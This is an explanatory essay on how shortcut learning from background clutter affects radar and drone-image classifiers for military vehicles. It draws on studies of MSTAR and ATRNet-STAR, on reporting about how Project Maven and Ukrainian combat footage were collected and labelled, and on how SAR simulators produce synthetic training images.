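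Branwen finds a likely origin for the story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a simple network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered hearing a talk on such a network at about that time and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and Kanal's team was already working with a filter that removes overall brightness. Branwen thinks people turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding as they retold the story.

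The essay calls the problem real but exaggerated. Developers now usually standardise the brightness of their images, vary them during training, start from networks pretrained on large photo collections, and draw heat maps of the pixels that influence an answer. With these steps, a network is unlikely to rely only on brightness without anyone noticing. One of the real cases in the essay comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box of specimens at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so they gave clues to the class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

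The bubbles are an example of a *shortcut*, a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not what the designers wanted the network to recognise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes the general pattern. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) summarises it as networks taking the easiest available cue, which is often not the intended one. In military vehicle recognition, the best documented shortcut is the ground around the vehicle.

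### The grass in MSTAR

Most of the evidence comes from MSTAR, the radar dataset that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) calls it the most popular SAR dataset and warns of its weaknesses. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it.

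An aircraft imaged the MSTAR vehicles with an X-band radar (wavelength about three centimetres) at a resolution of 0.3 metres. Besides the five types named earlier, MSTAR includes the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and three wheeled armoured vehicles, the BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70. Researchers work with *chips*, small images each cut out around one object. Every MSTAR vehicle stands on grass in the middle of its chip.

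Recent networks get about 99 per cent right in the standard test, where they are trained on images taken at 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15. Zhou and colleagues consider the benchmark nearly saturated and suspect that some models' scores depend on correlations that hold only within one dataset.

Radar specialists call the echoes from the surroundings *clutter*. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that even grass varies in how it reflects radar, depending on its height, density and water content. *SARATR-X* attributes the problem to a strong correlation between vehicle types and the places where the radar recorded them. Suppose the T-72 stood on a damp patch and the BMP-2 on a drier one, and the radar recorded both at 17 degrees for the training set and at 15 degrees for the test set. The grass would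 look almost the same at both angles, so a network could use the damp patch to identify the T-72 in both sets. Shaya notes that the collection details that could confirm this explanation are not public.

Li and colleagues did find two measurable traces of the correlation. One is the texture of the clutter. The other is the *signal-to-clutter ratio*, which compares the mean brightness of the vehicle, $\bar m_{\text{veh}}$, with that of the ground around it, $\bar m_{\text{clu}}$:

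$$\mathrm{SCR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\bar m_{\text{veh}}}{\bar m_{\text{clu}}}$$

A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, the typical ratio differs between vehicle types, but for each type it is nearly the same in the training and test sets. A network can therefore lower its training loss by using the ground. Doing so also raises its score on the standard test, as the background rule did in the two-cue example.

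### Twenty years of warnings

Researchers knew that classifiers could rely on the background before deep learning reached the field. Shaya reports that Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by relying on background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating the results to real conditions. In 2018, F. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified more than 40 per cent of images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

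Also in 2018, Heiligers and Huizing drew heat maps for a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on background clutter for six of the ten classes. Branwen expects this kind of diagnostic to expose shortcuts, and here it did. Even so, researchers continued to use MSTAR scores as their usual evidence that a method was good.

Two results from this period appear to conflict because the networks were trained on different images. Heiligers and Huizing trained on cut-out vehicles and reached 97.2 per cent accuracy with nothing else in the image, which shows how much a network can learn from the vehicle alone. Belloni and colleagues, in a paper published in 2021, altered the images given to a network trained on complete ones. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 27 per cent when they masked the vehicle and to 33 per cent when they removed the clutter. The clutter result is a closer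 measure of what that network used, but it also includes the effect of large blank areas, which were absent from the training images.

Li and colleagues tried to put a number on the clutter's contribution. They divided each chip into vehicle, shadow and clutter and applied the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly among several players. The players here are the three regions. The result $v$ is the network's raw score for the correct class when some regions are visible and noise replaces the others. Writing $C$ for clutter, $T$ for the vehicle and $S$ for its shadow, the clutter's contribution is

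$$\phi_C=\tfrac13\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(C,T)-v(T)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(C,S)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(C,T,S)-v(T,S)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change in score from adding clutter to the regions already visible. The weights average this change over all possible orders of adding the three regions.

Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 per cent in AM-CNN, which was designed for radar, to 50 per cent in ConvNeXt-Tiny, which comes from ordinary computer vision. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2 per cent, although the vehicle's share was only 27 per cent. In a smaller network, A-ConvNet, the vehicle region lowered the score for the correct class in the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground. Filling regions with noise is as unnatural to a trained network as blanking them, so the exact shares should be read with some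 caution, but choosing among the eight networks by test accuracy would still have meant picking the one that depended most on clutter.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya reduces the problem of networks meeting blanked-out regions they never saw in training by training a new network for each of four kinds of input and testing it on the same kind. The full chip is the ordinary image. The background-only input has a square around the vehicle set to zero, and the vehicle-only input has everything outside such a square set to zero. The mask-position input contains no radar data, only a map of the square's position, and is used to test whether a vehicle's position in the chip reveals its type.

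Each experiment uses one square size for all chips, so the network can't infer the vehicle's size from the square. Shaya also rescales the contrast using only the visible pixels, because otherwise the brightness of a hidden vehicle would affect the rest of the image. The network is ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs. Every figure is the mean of three runs with different random seeds.

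| Test | Full chip | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not applicable | 10.0% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background figure, Shaya removed the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 chip, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle in 73.3 per cent of the test chips. Removing only the central 64 by 64 pixels raised this to 74.9 per cent. The extra ground next to the vehicle made so little difference that the cue must be spread through the whole background, and leftover scraps of vehicle or shadow are an unlikely explanation. A small network without pretraining reached 61.8 per cent on the 16-pixel frame and 39.9 per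 cent on an 8-pixel frame.

Shaya standardised the contrast, flipped and shifted the images during training, and started from a network pretrained on photographs. These are among the safeguards that make the tank story implausible today. They prevent a network from relying on overall brightness or on an exact position in the image, but they leave the texture of the grass intact, so a network could still rely on that.

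### A larger dataset with the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. A drone recorded them in two radar bands and at four angles, from 15 to 60 degrees below the horizontal. The vehicles are off-centre in their image chips. The published total of 194,324 images counts each view twice, in two coordinate systems, so there are 97,375 separate chips.

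Liu and colleagues criticise MSTAR for its clean grass backgrounds and for the false correlation between vehicle and background. Their own dataset has varied scenes but still contains this correlation. With the vehicle blanked out, Shaya's network still identified 63.3 per cent of the test chips, 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The vehicle's position in the chip explains very little of this, since accuracy with the mask-position input was only 5.2 per cent.

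The kind of scene explains little either. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland and bare-soil images, so recognising one of those scenes narrows the choice. But less than a tenth of the chips come from these two scenes, and guessing the vehicle from the scene alone would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The network must be recognising something much more specific, probably the individual patch of ground where a vehicle stood. Liu and colleagues concede that they seldom moved the vehicles because of the time and cost involved.

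Randomly assigning 70 per cent of the chips to the training set and 30 per cent to the test set makes this worse. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (different orientations of the outgoing and returning waves), so the same patch of ground appears in four closely related chips. If the split treated every chip independently, the chance that a test chip has at least one of the other three chips from the same view in the training set is $1-0.3^3$, or about 97 per cent.

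The full-chip score of 90.8 per cent is lower than the 96.0 per cent that Liu and colleagues report for a related ConvNeXt network. In this experiment, Shaya limited training to 800 chips per vehicle type for each of the four inputs.

### What masking can prove

The background-only scores show that the background contains enough information for a high score, but not that a network trained on full chips uses it. The vehicle-only input scored 98.5 per cent on MSTAR and 87.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, so a high score doesn't require the background. A network could in principle get nearly all of its 99 per cent from the vehicle, and the benchmark score would be the same whether or not it used the background.

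The vehicle-only input also includes background. On ATRNet-STAR, the visible square measures 80 by 80 pixels, while the box around a typical vehicle measures 45 by 45, so about two thirds of the square is ground and shadow. The MSTAR figure has the same weakness. Heiligers and Huizing's result of 97.2 per cent, for vehicles cut out along their outlines, is better evidence that a network can recognise vehicles without the background.

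To test whether a network relies on the vehicle or the background, researchers have to change the background and leave the vehicle in place. Geng and colleagues did this in 2023 by swapping the background clutter in MSTAR test images, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, according to Shaya. The swap can leave visible seams, which might themselves confuse a network. Testing on images taken in new places avoids the seams but changes other things as well.

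### A change of scene

The ATRNet-STAR dataset includes a test of how well networks recognise vehicles against new backgrounds. In Liu and colleagues' test, networks train on images from two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then classify the same vehicle types in the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's network correctly classified 96.8 per cent of held-back image chips from the training scenes but only 22.8 per cent of chips from the new ones.

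When the network could see only the square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. It improved in all three, from 23.9 to 32.5 per cent in the factory, from 22.2 to 30.2 in the city and from 20.0 to 23.9 in the woodland. When the network could see only the background, accuracy was 75.6 per cent in the training scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new ones, hardly more than the position of the mask alone gave. The surroundings had helped the network slightly in the training scenes but lowered its accuracy in the new ones.

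Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network, and learned associations between ground and vehicle type are the most natural explanation. But part of the eight-point gain may come from a change in contrast. In a city chip, a very bright wall affects the contrast setting for the whole image, so the vehicle can appear darker than it did on open ground. Masking the wall restores the vehicle's contrast. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the learned associations.

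Eight points is also a small part of the loss. Between the training scenes and the new ones, accuracy fell by 74 points with full chips and by 64 points with the background masked. Some of the remaining loss must come from changes that no mask around the vehicle can remove. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and roadside trees whose radar shadows hide a vehicle. They also describe *layover*, in which the echo from a tall object, such as a tree, overlaps the echo from the vehicle beside it. A network trained only on vehicles on open ground would have trouble with both, even if it had never used the ground as a cue.

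### A model pretrained on radar images

Shaya tested whether a network pretrained on radar images would rely more on the vehicle than ConvNeXt, which learned its first features from photographs. The test used SARATR-X, a *foundation model*, meaning a large pretrained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its developers had pretrained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 unlabelled radar images.

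On full chips the two networks were nearly equal, at 99.1 per cent each on MSTAR and at 91.3 per cent for SARATR-X against 90.8 for ConvNeXt on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR, against 73.3 for ConvNeXt, and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, against 63.3. It did better with every seed. Shaya takes this to mean that SARATR-X relies on the background more. The result shows that SARATR-X extracts more from the background when it has nothing else. It probably also relies on the background more when classifying full chips, but the test did not measure that.

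Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about terrain, but says this is untested. For MSTAR, there may also be a simpler explanation. *SARATR-X* lists MSTAR among its 14 pretraining datasets, so the model had probably processed the same grass before, though without labels. This can't explain the advantage on ATRNet-STAR, which was not among the 14.

Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem of new scenes. SARATR-X correctly classified 16.8 per cent of the full chips from these scenes, and 26.1 per cent when given only the square around the vehicle. ConvNeXt did better on both, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order on full chips, with 19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 per cent for ConvNeXt. In both studies, both networks misclassified most of the images.

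Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that tests one foundation model with one training recipe. It uses only the brightness of the radar echo, without the phase information that some recognition methods use. Its MSTAR results are the best supported, because they repeat with a modern network what others had found with older ones. The scene-change result has less support. The low full-chip scores agree with those of Liu and colleagues, but only Shaya has reported the gain from masking, which was measured on cars, buses and lorries. Nobody in this line of work has measured the same effect on tanks, because MSTAR offers no comparable change of scene.

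### Reducing the dependence on background

The most direct remedy is to remove the background from images before they enter the network. This barely lowers scores on MSTAR, where vehicle-only inputs scored 97.2 and 98.5 per cent. Under the change of scene, it raised ConvNeXt's score by eight points and SARATR-X's by nine.

Developers can also give the network a second task that requires it to locate the vehicle, because a label such as "T-72" does not show which pixels belong to the tank. HDANet, a radar network that also learns to *segment* the image (mark the pixels that belong to the vehicle), had the best score in the scene-change test of Liu and colleagues. It scored 33.6 per cent, while the other networks that used only echo brightness scored between 12.9 and 21.6 per cent. Its lead was largest in the woodland, where it scored 27.6 per cent and the next best of that group scored 6.8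 per cent. HDANet also differs from the others in its attention mechanism, the part that weights regions of the image, so segmentation may not explain all of its lead.

Two networks that also processed the phase of the radar signal reached 26.1 and 29.7 per cent in the new scenes. But in familiar scenes they did worse than the best brightness-only network, scoring 80.9 and 88.2 per cent against its 96.4 per cent.

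Another approach keeps the background in the image but breaks its connection with the label. Geng and colleagues did this by swapping clutter during training. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each MSTAR image so that its signal-to-clutter ratio became a random value between 11 and 14 decibels, whatever the vehicle. The clutter's share of the networks' scores fell, which confirms that the ratio was part of the shortcut. Networks with many parameters continued to use the clutter's texture, which rescaling does not change, so removing one shortcut may leave a network free to use another.

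Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and vehicle-only scores with every benchmark result. This takes two extra training runs per test and would have immediately exposed the weakness of ATRNet-STAR's random split.

Using a mask is harder in the field than on a benchmark. Shaya positioned the squares using the boxes supplied with ATRNet-STAR, but a fielded system needs a detector to find the vehicle first, and detectors also perform worse in new scenes. Liu and colleagues scored six detectors on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for missed vehicles, false alarms and wrong labels. DiffDet4SAR, which did best in the new scenes, scored 37.2 there and 90.9 in familiar ones.

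## How military images are collected and labelled

The background shortcut in ATRNet-STAR arose during collection, because moving the vehicles more often would have taken too much time and money. Armies that gather images during a war have even less control over what they record. Their drones fly where they are needed for missions, and developers later train classifiers on whatever the cameras recorded.

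Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a chain of data creation, collection, organisation and use. Images drop out along the way, and rarely at random. If $p_{\text{war}}(x,y)$ is the distribution of all the images and correct labels that the war could supply, the distribution in the training set is

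$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{war}}(x,y)\,s_{\text{film}}\,s_{\text{keep}}\,s_{\text{label}}\,s_{\text{release}}$$

Each $s$ is the fraction of images of one kind that gets through one of four steps: filming, keeping, labelling, and release to developers. The fractions multiply, so small losses compound, and a zero at any step removes that kind of image.

Suppose an area contains 1,000 tanks in the open and 1,000 under camouflage netting. Drones film half of the open tanks and a tenth of the netted ones. The archive keeps half of all footage. Annotators recognise and label 90 per cent of the open tanks in it and 30 per cent of the netted ones. Developers who receive all the labelled footage get 225 open tanks and 15 netted ones, a ratio of 15 to 1, although the area contains equal numbers of each. Twice as many flights would produce 450 and 30. The extra netted tanks would help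 the network, but the ratio would stay the same.

These fractions are invented, since armies do not publish the real ones.

### Where the drones flew

The best documented case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 to search drone video for objects automatically. Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about it in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book favourably but raises the possibility that Manson sometimes received a curated view. Maven's budget is classified and the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so outsiders have little to check her account against.

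Maven's founders were worried about a future war with China, but Manson told The Wire China that the team started with images from countries such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American forces were fighting there and drones were already overhead. According to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the drones were the small ScanEagle and two larger ones that fly at medium altitude, the MQ-1C Gray Eagle and the MQ-9 Reaper. Their video looks roughly like the view in Google Earth.

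This choice of places affected which objects the cameras recorded. Insurgents have few tanks, air-defence launchers or warships, so the footage probably contained few of them. Consistent with this, Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the AI was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

The opponent's weapons also affect the camera angle. A Reaper drone can circle over a village for hours only if nobody there can shoot it down. According to Kraus, Maven began training models on satellite photos in 2020, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. A satellite photographs a truck from much higher up than a drone does, so the truck covers fewer pixels. An army can therefore have years of close, steady drone video but few images that match what it would see in a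 war against a well-armed state.

Bad weather probably removes more images. Cloud hides the ground from an ordinary camera, and crews cancel flights in storms and icing conditions. The missing flights matter when developers move the detector to a different aircraft or sensor. They would do no harm if the detector ran only on the same aircraft, because it would stay on the ground in that weather too.

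### What the archives kept

Allen reports that a single drone produced many terabytes of sensor data a day, and that a team of analysts working round the clock could examine only a fraction of it. Most of the data disappeared unseen.

Maven's team was offered several years of old video that had been sitting in cupboards, but could not integrate it with current systems, Manson told The Wire China. The team had to persuade other groups to let it collect new material, such as video from helicopters, so the first training data depended partly on which groups agreed.

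Secrecy also limited which images developers could use. Before Maven officially existed, one of its founders paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. According to Kraus, the startup trained it on unclassified drone videos. Footage of the most sensitive targets is more likely to be classified, so outside developers probably receive less of it.

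None of these accounts describes how units decided which recordings to keep. If they mostly saved recordings of attacks and other incidents, ordinary traffic and empty roads would be under-represented. A detector needs many images of these ordinary scenes to learn what to ignore.

### Who drew the boxes

According to Allen, people labelled more than 150,000 images one at a time for Maven's first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. He does not say how many went to each algorithm. At an assumed one minute per image, labelling 150,000 images takes 2,500 hours, and labelling a million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

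Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label images. Manson told The Wire China that their labels were inconsistent and not good enough, and that some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Maven then hired a series of commercial firms, with mixed results.

The Intercept (2019) obtained emails about one of these arrangements. In October 2017, Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that divides large jobs into tiny tasks for people working online. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area at once. Crowd workers marked buildings, trees and other objects without knowing that the work was for Google or the military. An account executive at CrowdFlower described this arrangement as normal. A former worker said that workers usually received a reason for a task,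 such as helping machines to recognise a product, but not the customer's name.

Without training, crowd workers can tell a building from a tree, but few could tell a T-72 tank from a T-62. Those who don't know the images are military also have no reason to look for the difference. The choice of annotators therefore probably limits which classes a dataset can include. Crowd workers can label many vehicles cheaply, but identifying one as a T-72 requires specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

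The instructions given to workers matter as much as the workers themselves. The Intercept reports that Google's engineers improved their guidelines during the first month and that the results improved as well. Labelling rules have to specify details such as whether the box around a tank includes its gun. A T-72 with its gun pointing forward is about nine and a half metres long. At half a metre per pixel, its box would be 19 pixels long with the gun and 14 with only the hull. If developers change such a rule halfway through and keep the old labels, the training set will contain boxes drawn under both rules.

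Labelling has since become a large business. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, according to The Wire China. Allen put the price of all of Maven at about $70 million in 2017. Manson's book excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, suggests that the labelling company Scale AI owes part of its rise to the programme, but she told The Wire China that problems with labelling continue.

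### What the first labels produced

Maven's first algorithms reached users in December 2017. That month, Allen reported that military intelligence users in the campaign against ISIS strongly praised them. Manson's later account, based on hundreds of interviews, is much less favourable and probably more reliable.

*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the first trials, at Baladogle in Somalia. The software analysed every video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. The analysts soon stopped using it, and resumed only after Maven sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust the settings. During one live operation, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, but more than half of its detections were wrong,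 according to Kraus.

The flickering may be partly due to the labels, because annotators had marked single images. A network trained on single images doesn't learn that a truck visible in one frame will normally still be there a thirtieth of a second later.

### Objects that nobody labels

In the netting example, annotators labelled 15 of the 50 netted tanks in the archive, but the other 35 are still in the images. If developers train a detector on those images, the loss treats every area outside a box as background, so the 35 missed tanks count as examples of background. Netted tanks are therefore labelled "tank" in 30 per cent of cases and "background" in 70 per cent. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when outputs match label frequencies, so the detector minimises its loss by giving netted tanks a "tank" score of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it will not show them to the operator.

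The network therefore learns less about concealed vehicles, because drones film them less often and annotators leave some of the filmed examples unlabelled, which teaches the network to ignore them. Annotators could reduce the second problem by watching the video until a tank drives out from under its camouflage net and then labelling the earlier frames, but this takes much longer than labelling stills.

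Damaged vehicles also need their own labels, or the network won't learn to tell them from intact ones. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not help assess damage after a strike.

The most serious labelling problem is distinguishing civilians from fighters. Kraus writes that Maven's models sometimes helped operators by detecting people and vehicles, but the label "person" covers both fighters and civilians. Allen points out that drone footage can also help to determine whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities and may therefore be a lawful target. An annotator can seldom tell this from a single frame. Maven left part of the judgement to the operator. According to Hendrix, its team discussed whether to mark a person with a box or a filled blob, because a blob might hide a weapon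 on the person's shoulder.

A dataset can lack ambulances, tractors and buses even if nobody decided to exclude them. If annotators receive only frames in which somebody has already spotted something military, civilian vehicles appear only when they happen to be nearby, and nobody labels them. The network then has few examples of civilian vehicles and no class for them. No source shows how often this happens in military datasets, since armies seldom publish their labelling rules.

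### Combat footage in 2026

The war in Ukraine has produced far more video than Maven had in 2017. Nearly four years into the war, Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that would let allies train software on Ukrainian combat data. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*, citing a Reuters report, puts the archive at millions of hours. Fedorov called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in dealings with other countries, so the government has a reason to describe the collection favourably.

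In September 2026, Ukraine opened its Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training drone software, to British companies. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. The labelled objects include tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and several kinds of drone. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but officials in London say this is the first time a foreign government has gained access to the platform itself. The British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. All the figures come from the two governments.

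Ukraine anonymises the data, releases them after a delay to protect its soldiers, and requires companies to work inside a secure system from which they cannot download the dataset. Livingstone does not specify whether anonymising removes places and dates. If it does, developers lose information they need to prevent footage of the same field, filmed on the same afternoon, from appearing in both the training set and the test set.

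*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, plans to use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train models for drones. This is a vendor's claim, and we can't tell from the hours of footage how many frames have labels. Labelling one frame per second of that footage by hand, at a minute per frame, would take about 15,000 working years. A company with that much footage must therefore label a small sample or let software do most of the labelling. Any object the software misses stays unlabelled unless a person notices it.

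At one frame per second, the 5 million labelled Ukrainian frames cover about 1,400 hours, which is less than a thousandth of the two-million-hour archive. A person or a program therefore had to choose which footage to label.

Russia is building a similar supply. In October 2026, its defence ministry announced a service that gives drone developers access to processed video from multirotor and fixed-wing drones, including first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. More than 40 organisations had joined, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article repeats the ministry's own claim and doesn't give the number of hours, frames or labels.

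### One war, filmed from certain drones

Combat footage shows vehicles that crews have hidden to survive, scenes partly covered by smoke and debris, and wrecks beside working tanks, all of which benchmarks such as MSTAR lack. The Decoder notes that most countries have no comparable footage from a recent war of this intensity. The war has lasted through four full winters, so a developer with the whole archive should have plenty of footage with snow.

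The footage is still selective because of how armies use drones. What follows is inference, since neither government has published a breakdown of its data. An FPV attack drone usually flies towards a target that someone has already found, so its video shows the target getting larger until the picture ends, and contains much less of the search that came before. A detector trained on this video may work well in the last few hundred metres but badly at reconnaissance distances, where the task is to tell whether a few dark pixels are a vehicle.

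Each side also films mainly the other. Ukrainian data should therefore contain many Russian vehicles and positions, and Russian data many Ukrainian ones, including Western equipment. Both armies use T-72s and BMP-2s, but if almost every T-72 in a dataset is Russian, a network can learn to label any T-72 "enemy". That rule would fit the training data but misidentify Ukrainian T-72s.

Villages near the front have lost many of their inhabitants, so footage from there probably shows little normal traffic. A detector trained on it would have to handle a very different mix of vehicles in a city with thousands of delivery vans. The footage is also limited to Ukraine's landscape, which has fields, tree lines and towns but no jungle or tropical islands.

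These limits hardly matter for some users. A Ukrainian company that makes FPV drones for the same front has training images close to those its drones will process. A British company can expect a similar match when building equipment for Ukraine, but a weaker one for Royal Navy equipment.

### How training data age

Images collected at one point in a war become outdated as vehicles and their surroundings change. If crews weld metal cages over their turrets, the vehicles no longer have the outline that the network learned. If crews move unmodified vehicles from roads into barns, the old images also become less useful, because the surroundings and the visible parts of the vehicles are different.

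Sensors change as well. Both sides began to fly drones on fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming, which Manson says in Hendrix that nobody she had spoken to foresaw. Video sent by cable is free of radio interference, so it probably looks cleaner than older footage from radio-controlled drones. A network trained on one kind of footage may do worse on the other.

Weighting all images equally in the loss makes the dataset's ageing worse, because 50,000 new frames added to 5 million old ones carry only about one per cent of the total weight. Developers can give recent images more weight, but only after they notice the change and get labelled images of it.

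The delay between filming and training can be put into a simple formula. If a fraction $r$ of vehicles changes its appearance each month and new images reach the developers after $L$ months, the share of vehicles that look different from anything in the training data is

$$1-(1-r)^L$$

If 5 per cent changes each month, about 26 per cent will have changed after six months. The rate is invented, and Ukraine has not disclosed how long it holds data back, but the calculation shows how a security delay can leave data out of date.

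The clearest documented case of forced retraining is Maven in early 2022. Its algorithms had learned from images of other regions, and their detection scores fell sharply in Ukraine. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon and overnight retraining (Bateman and Manson). She told The Wire China that the scores then began to recover, but that this took time. Both accounts can be true, since one round of training may take a night while collecting and labelling enough images takes much longer.

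This is only partly a case of ageing, because the place, the season and the targets all changed at once. The turretless tanks come closest to strict ageing, since the fighting created a kind of object that older images did not show. The new images were also likely to age quickly. Tanks queuing on a road are unusually easy to find, and a detector trained on them has been given few examples of tanks dispersed among trees.

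### Whether combat footage ends the shortage

Training images are no longer scarce for some military objects, so Richbourg's complaint about "tiny data" in defence is out of date for them. MSTAR has a few thousand training images and Maven's first sets had 150,000, while Avengers AI Labs has more than 5 million frames of real targets. The shortage is probably over for a common Russian vehicle filmed from a common drone over Ukraine. New images are also collected every day, so developers working close to the front can replace old ones faster than any peacetime programme could.

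Having millions of frames helps much less with rare objects. An object that appears in one frame per million will appear in only about five frames out of 5 million, and all five may come from the same few seconds of video. Rare objects are often the most important targets. An army might own only a few of a particular radar or launcher, for example, and keep them far behind the front, where small drones seldom reach.

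A large archive from one war does not supply the images needed for another. In 2023, the United States began a major effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels. Maven's team later showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. Ocean spray on a drone boat's lens can interrupt tracking. According to Hendrix, getting the algorithms onto the drones also went badly because commercial manufacturers preferred their own software. Manson understands that this software was trained on less data.

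The pictures of Chinese ships also date from peacetime, so they presumably show intact vessels whose crews are not trying to hide from an attacker. Developers who want images of how those crews would behave during a war cannot collect them before one starts, so they have to simulate them or borrow from other sources.

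## Synthetic, civilian and web data as substitutes

Developers who cannot photograph a vehicle can simulate images of it, train on pictures of civilian vehicles, or adopt a model that another company has trained on web data. Simulated images help only if they reproduce the details a network uses to tell vehicles apart. Civilian images help only if a detector trained on vans and buses also detects tanks. A model trained on web data helps only if that data covered something like the task, which the user usually cannot check.

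*Synthetic data* are generated by a computer rather than recorded by a sensor. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes data that imitate an existing dataset from data computed from knowledge of how something works, such as the physics of a weighted die. The difference is large for military images. If no existing photograph shows a particular launcher, a program that imitates those photographs has no information about what it looks like, but a physics simulator can compute its appearance from a 3D model, if one is available.

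### How a simulator computes a radar image

A SAR simulator starts from a 3D model of the vehicle, made of small flat facets. The user assigns each facet a material, which determines how well it reflects radar, and sets the radar's viewing direction and angle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators that process these inputs differently.

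Salsa, from the French company Scalian DS, sends a dense grid of rays from the radar towards the vehicle. Each ray bounces off the facets as light bounces off a mirror, up to five times in this study. At the last facet, Salsa calculates the wave that returns to the radar. Many returns end up in the same pixel, and the simulator adds them up as waves:

$$s=\sum_n a_n\,e^{2\pi i\,d_n/\lambda}$$

Here $a_n$ is the strength of the $n$-th return, $d_n$ is the length of its path from the radar to the vehicle and back, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The size of $s$ gives the brightness of the pixel. Two equally strong returns cancel if their paths differ by half a wavelength. At MSTAR's three-centimetre wavelength, moving one surface 7.5 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by 15 millimetres, which can turn a bright pixel dark. Few 3D models of a tank are that accurate, and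 two real T-72s can easily differ by more. A simulated image therefore has, at best, the strong reflectors in roughly the right places with roughly the right brightness.

The result so far is an ideal image in which every reflector is a sharp point. A final step blurs the points to the real radar's resolution and adds noise.

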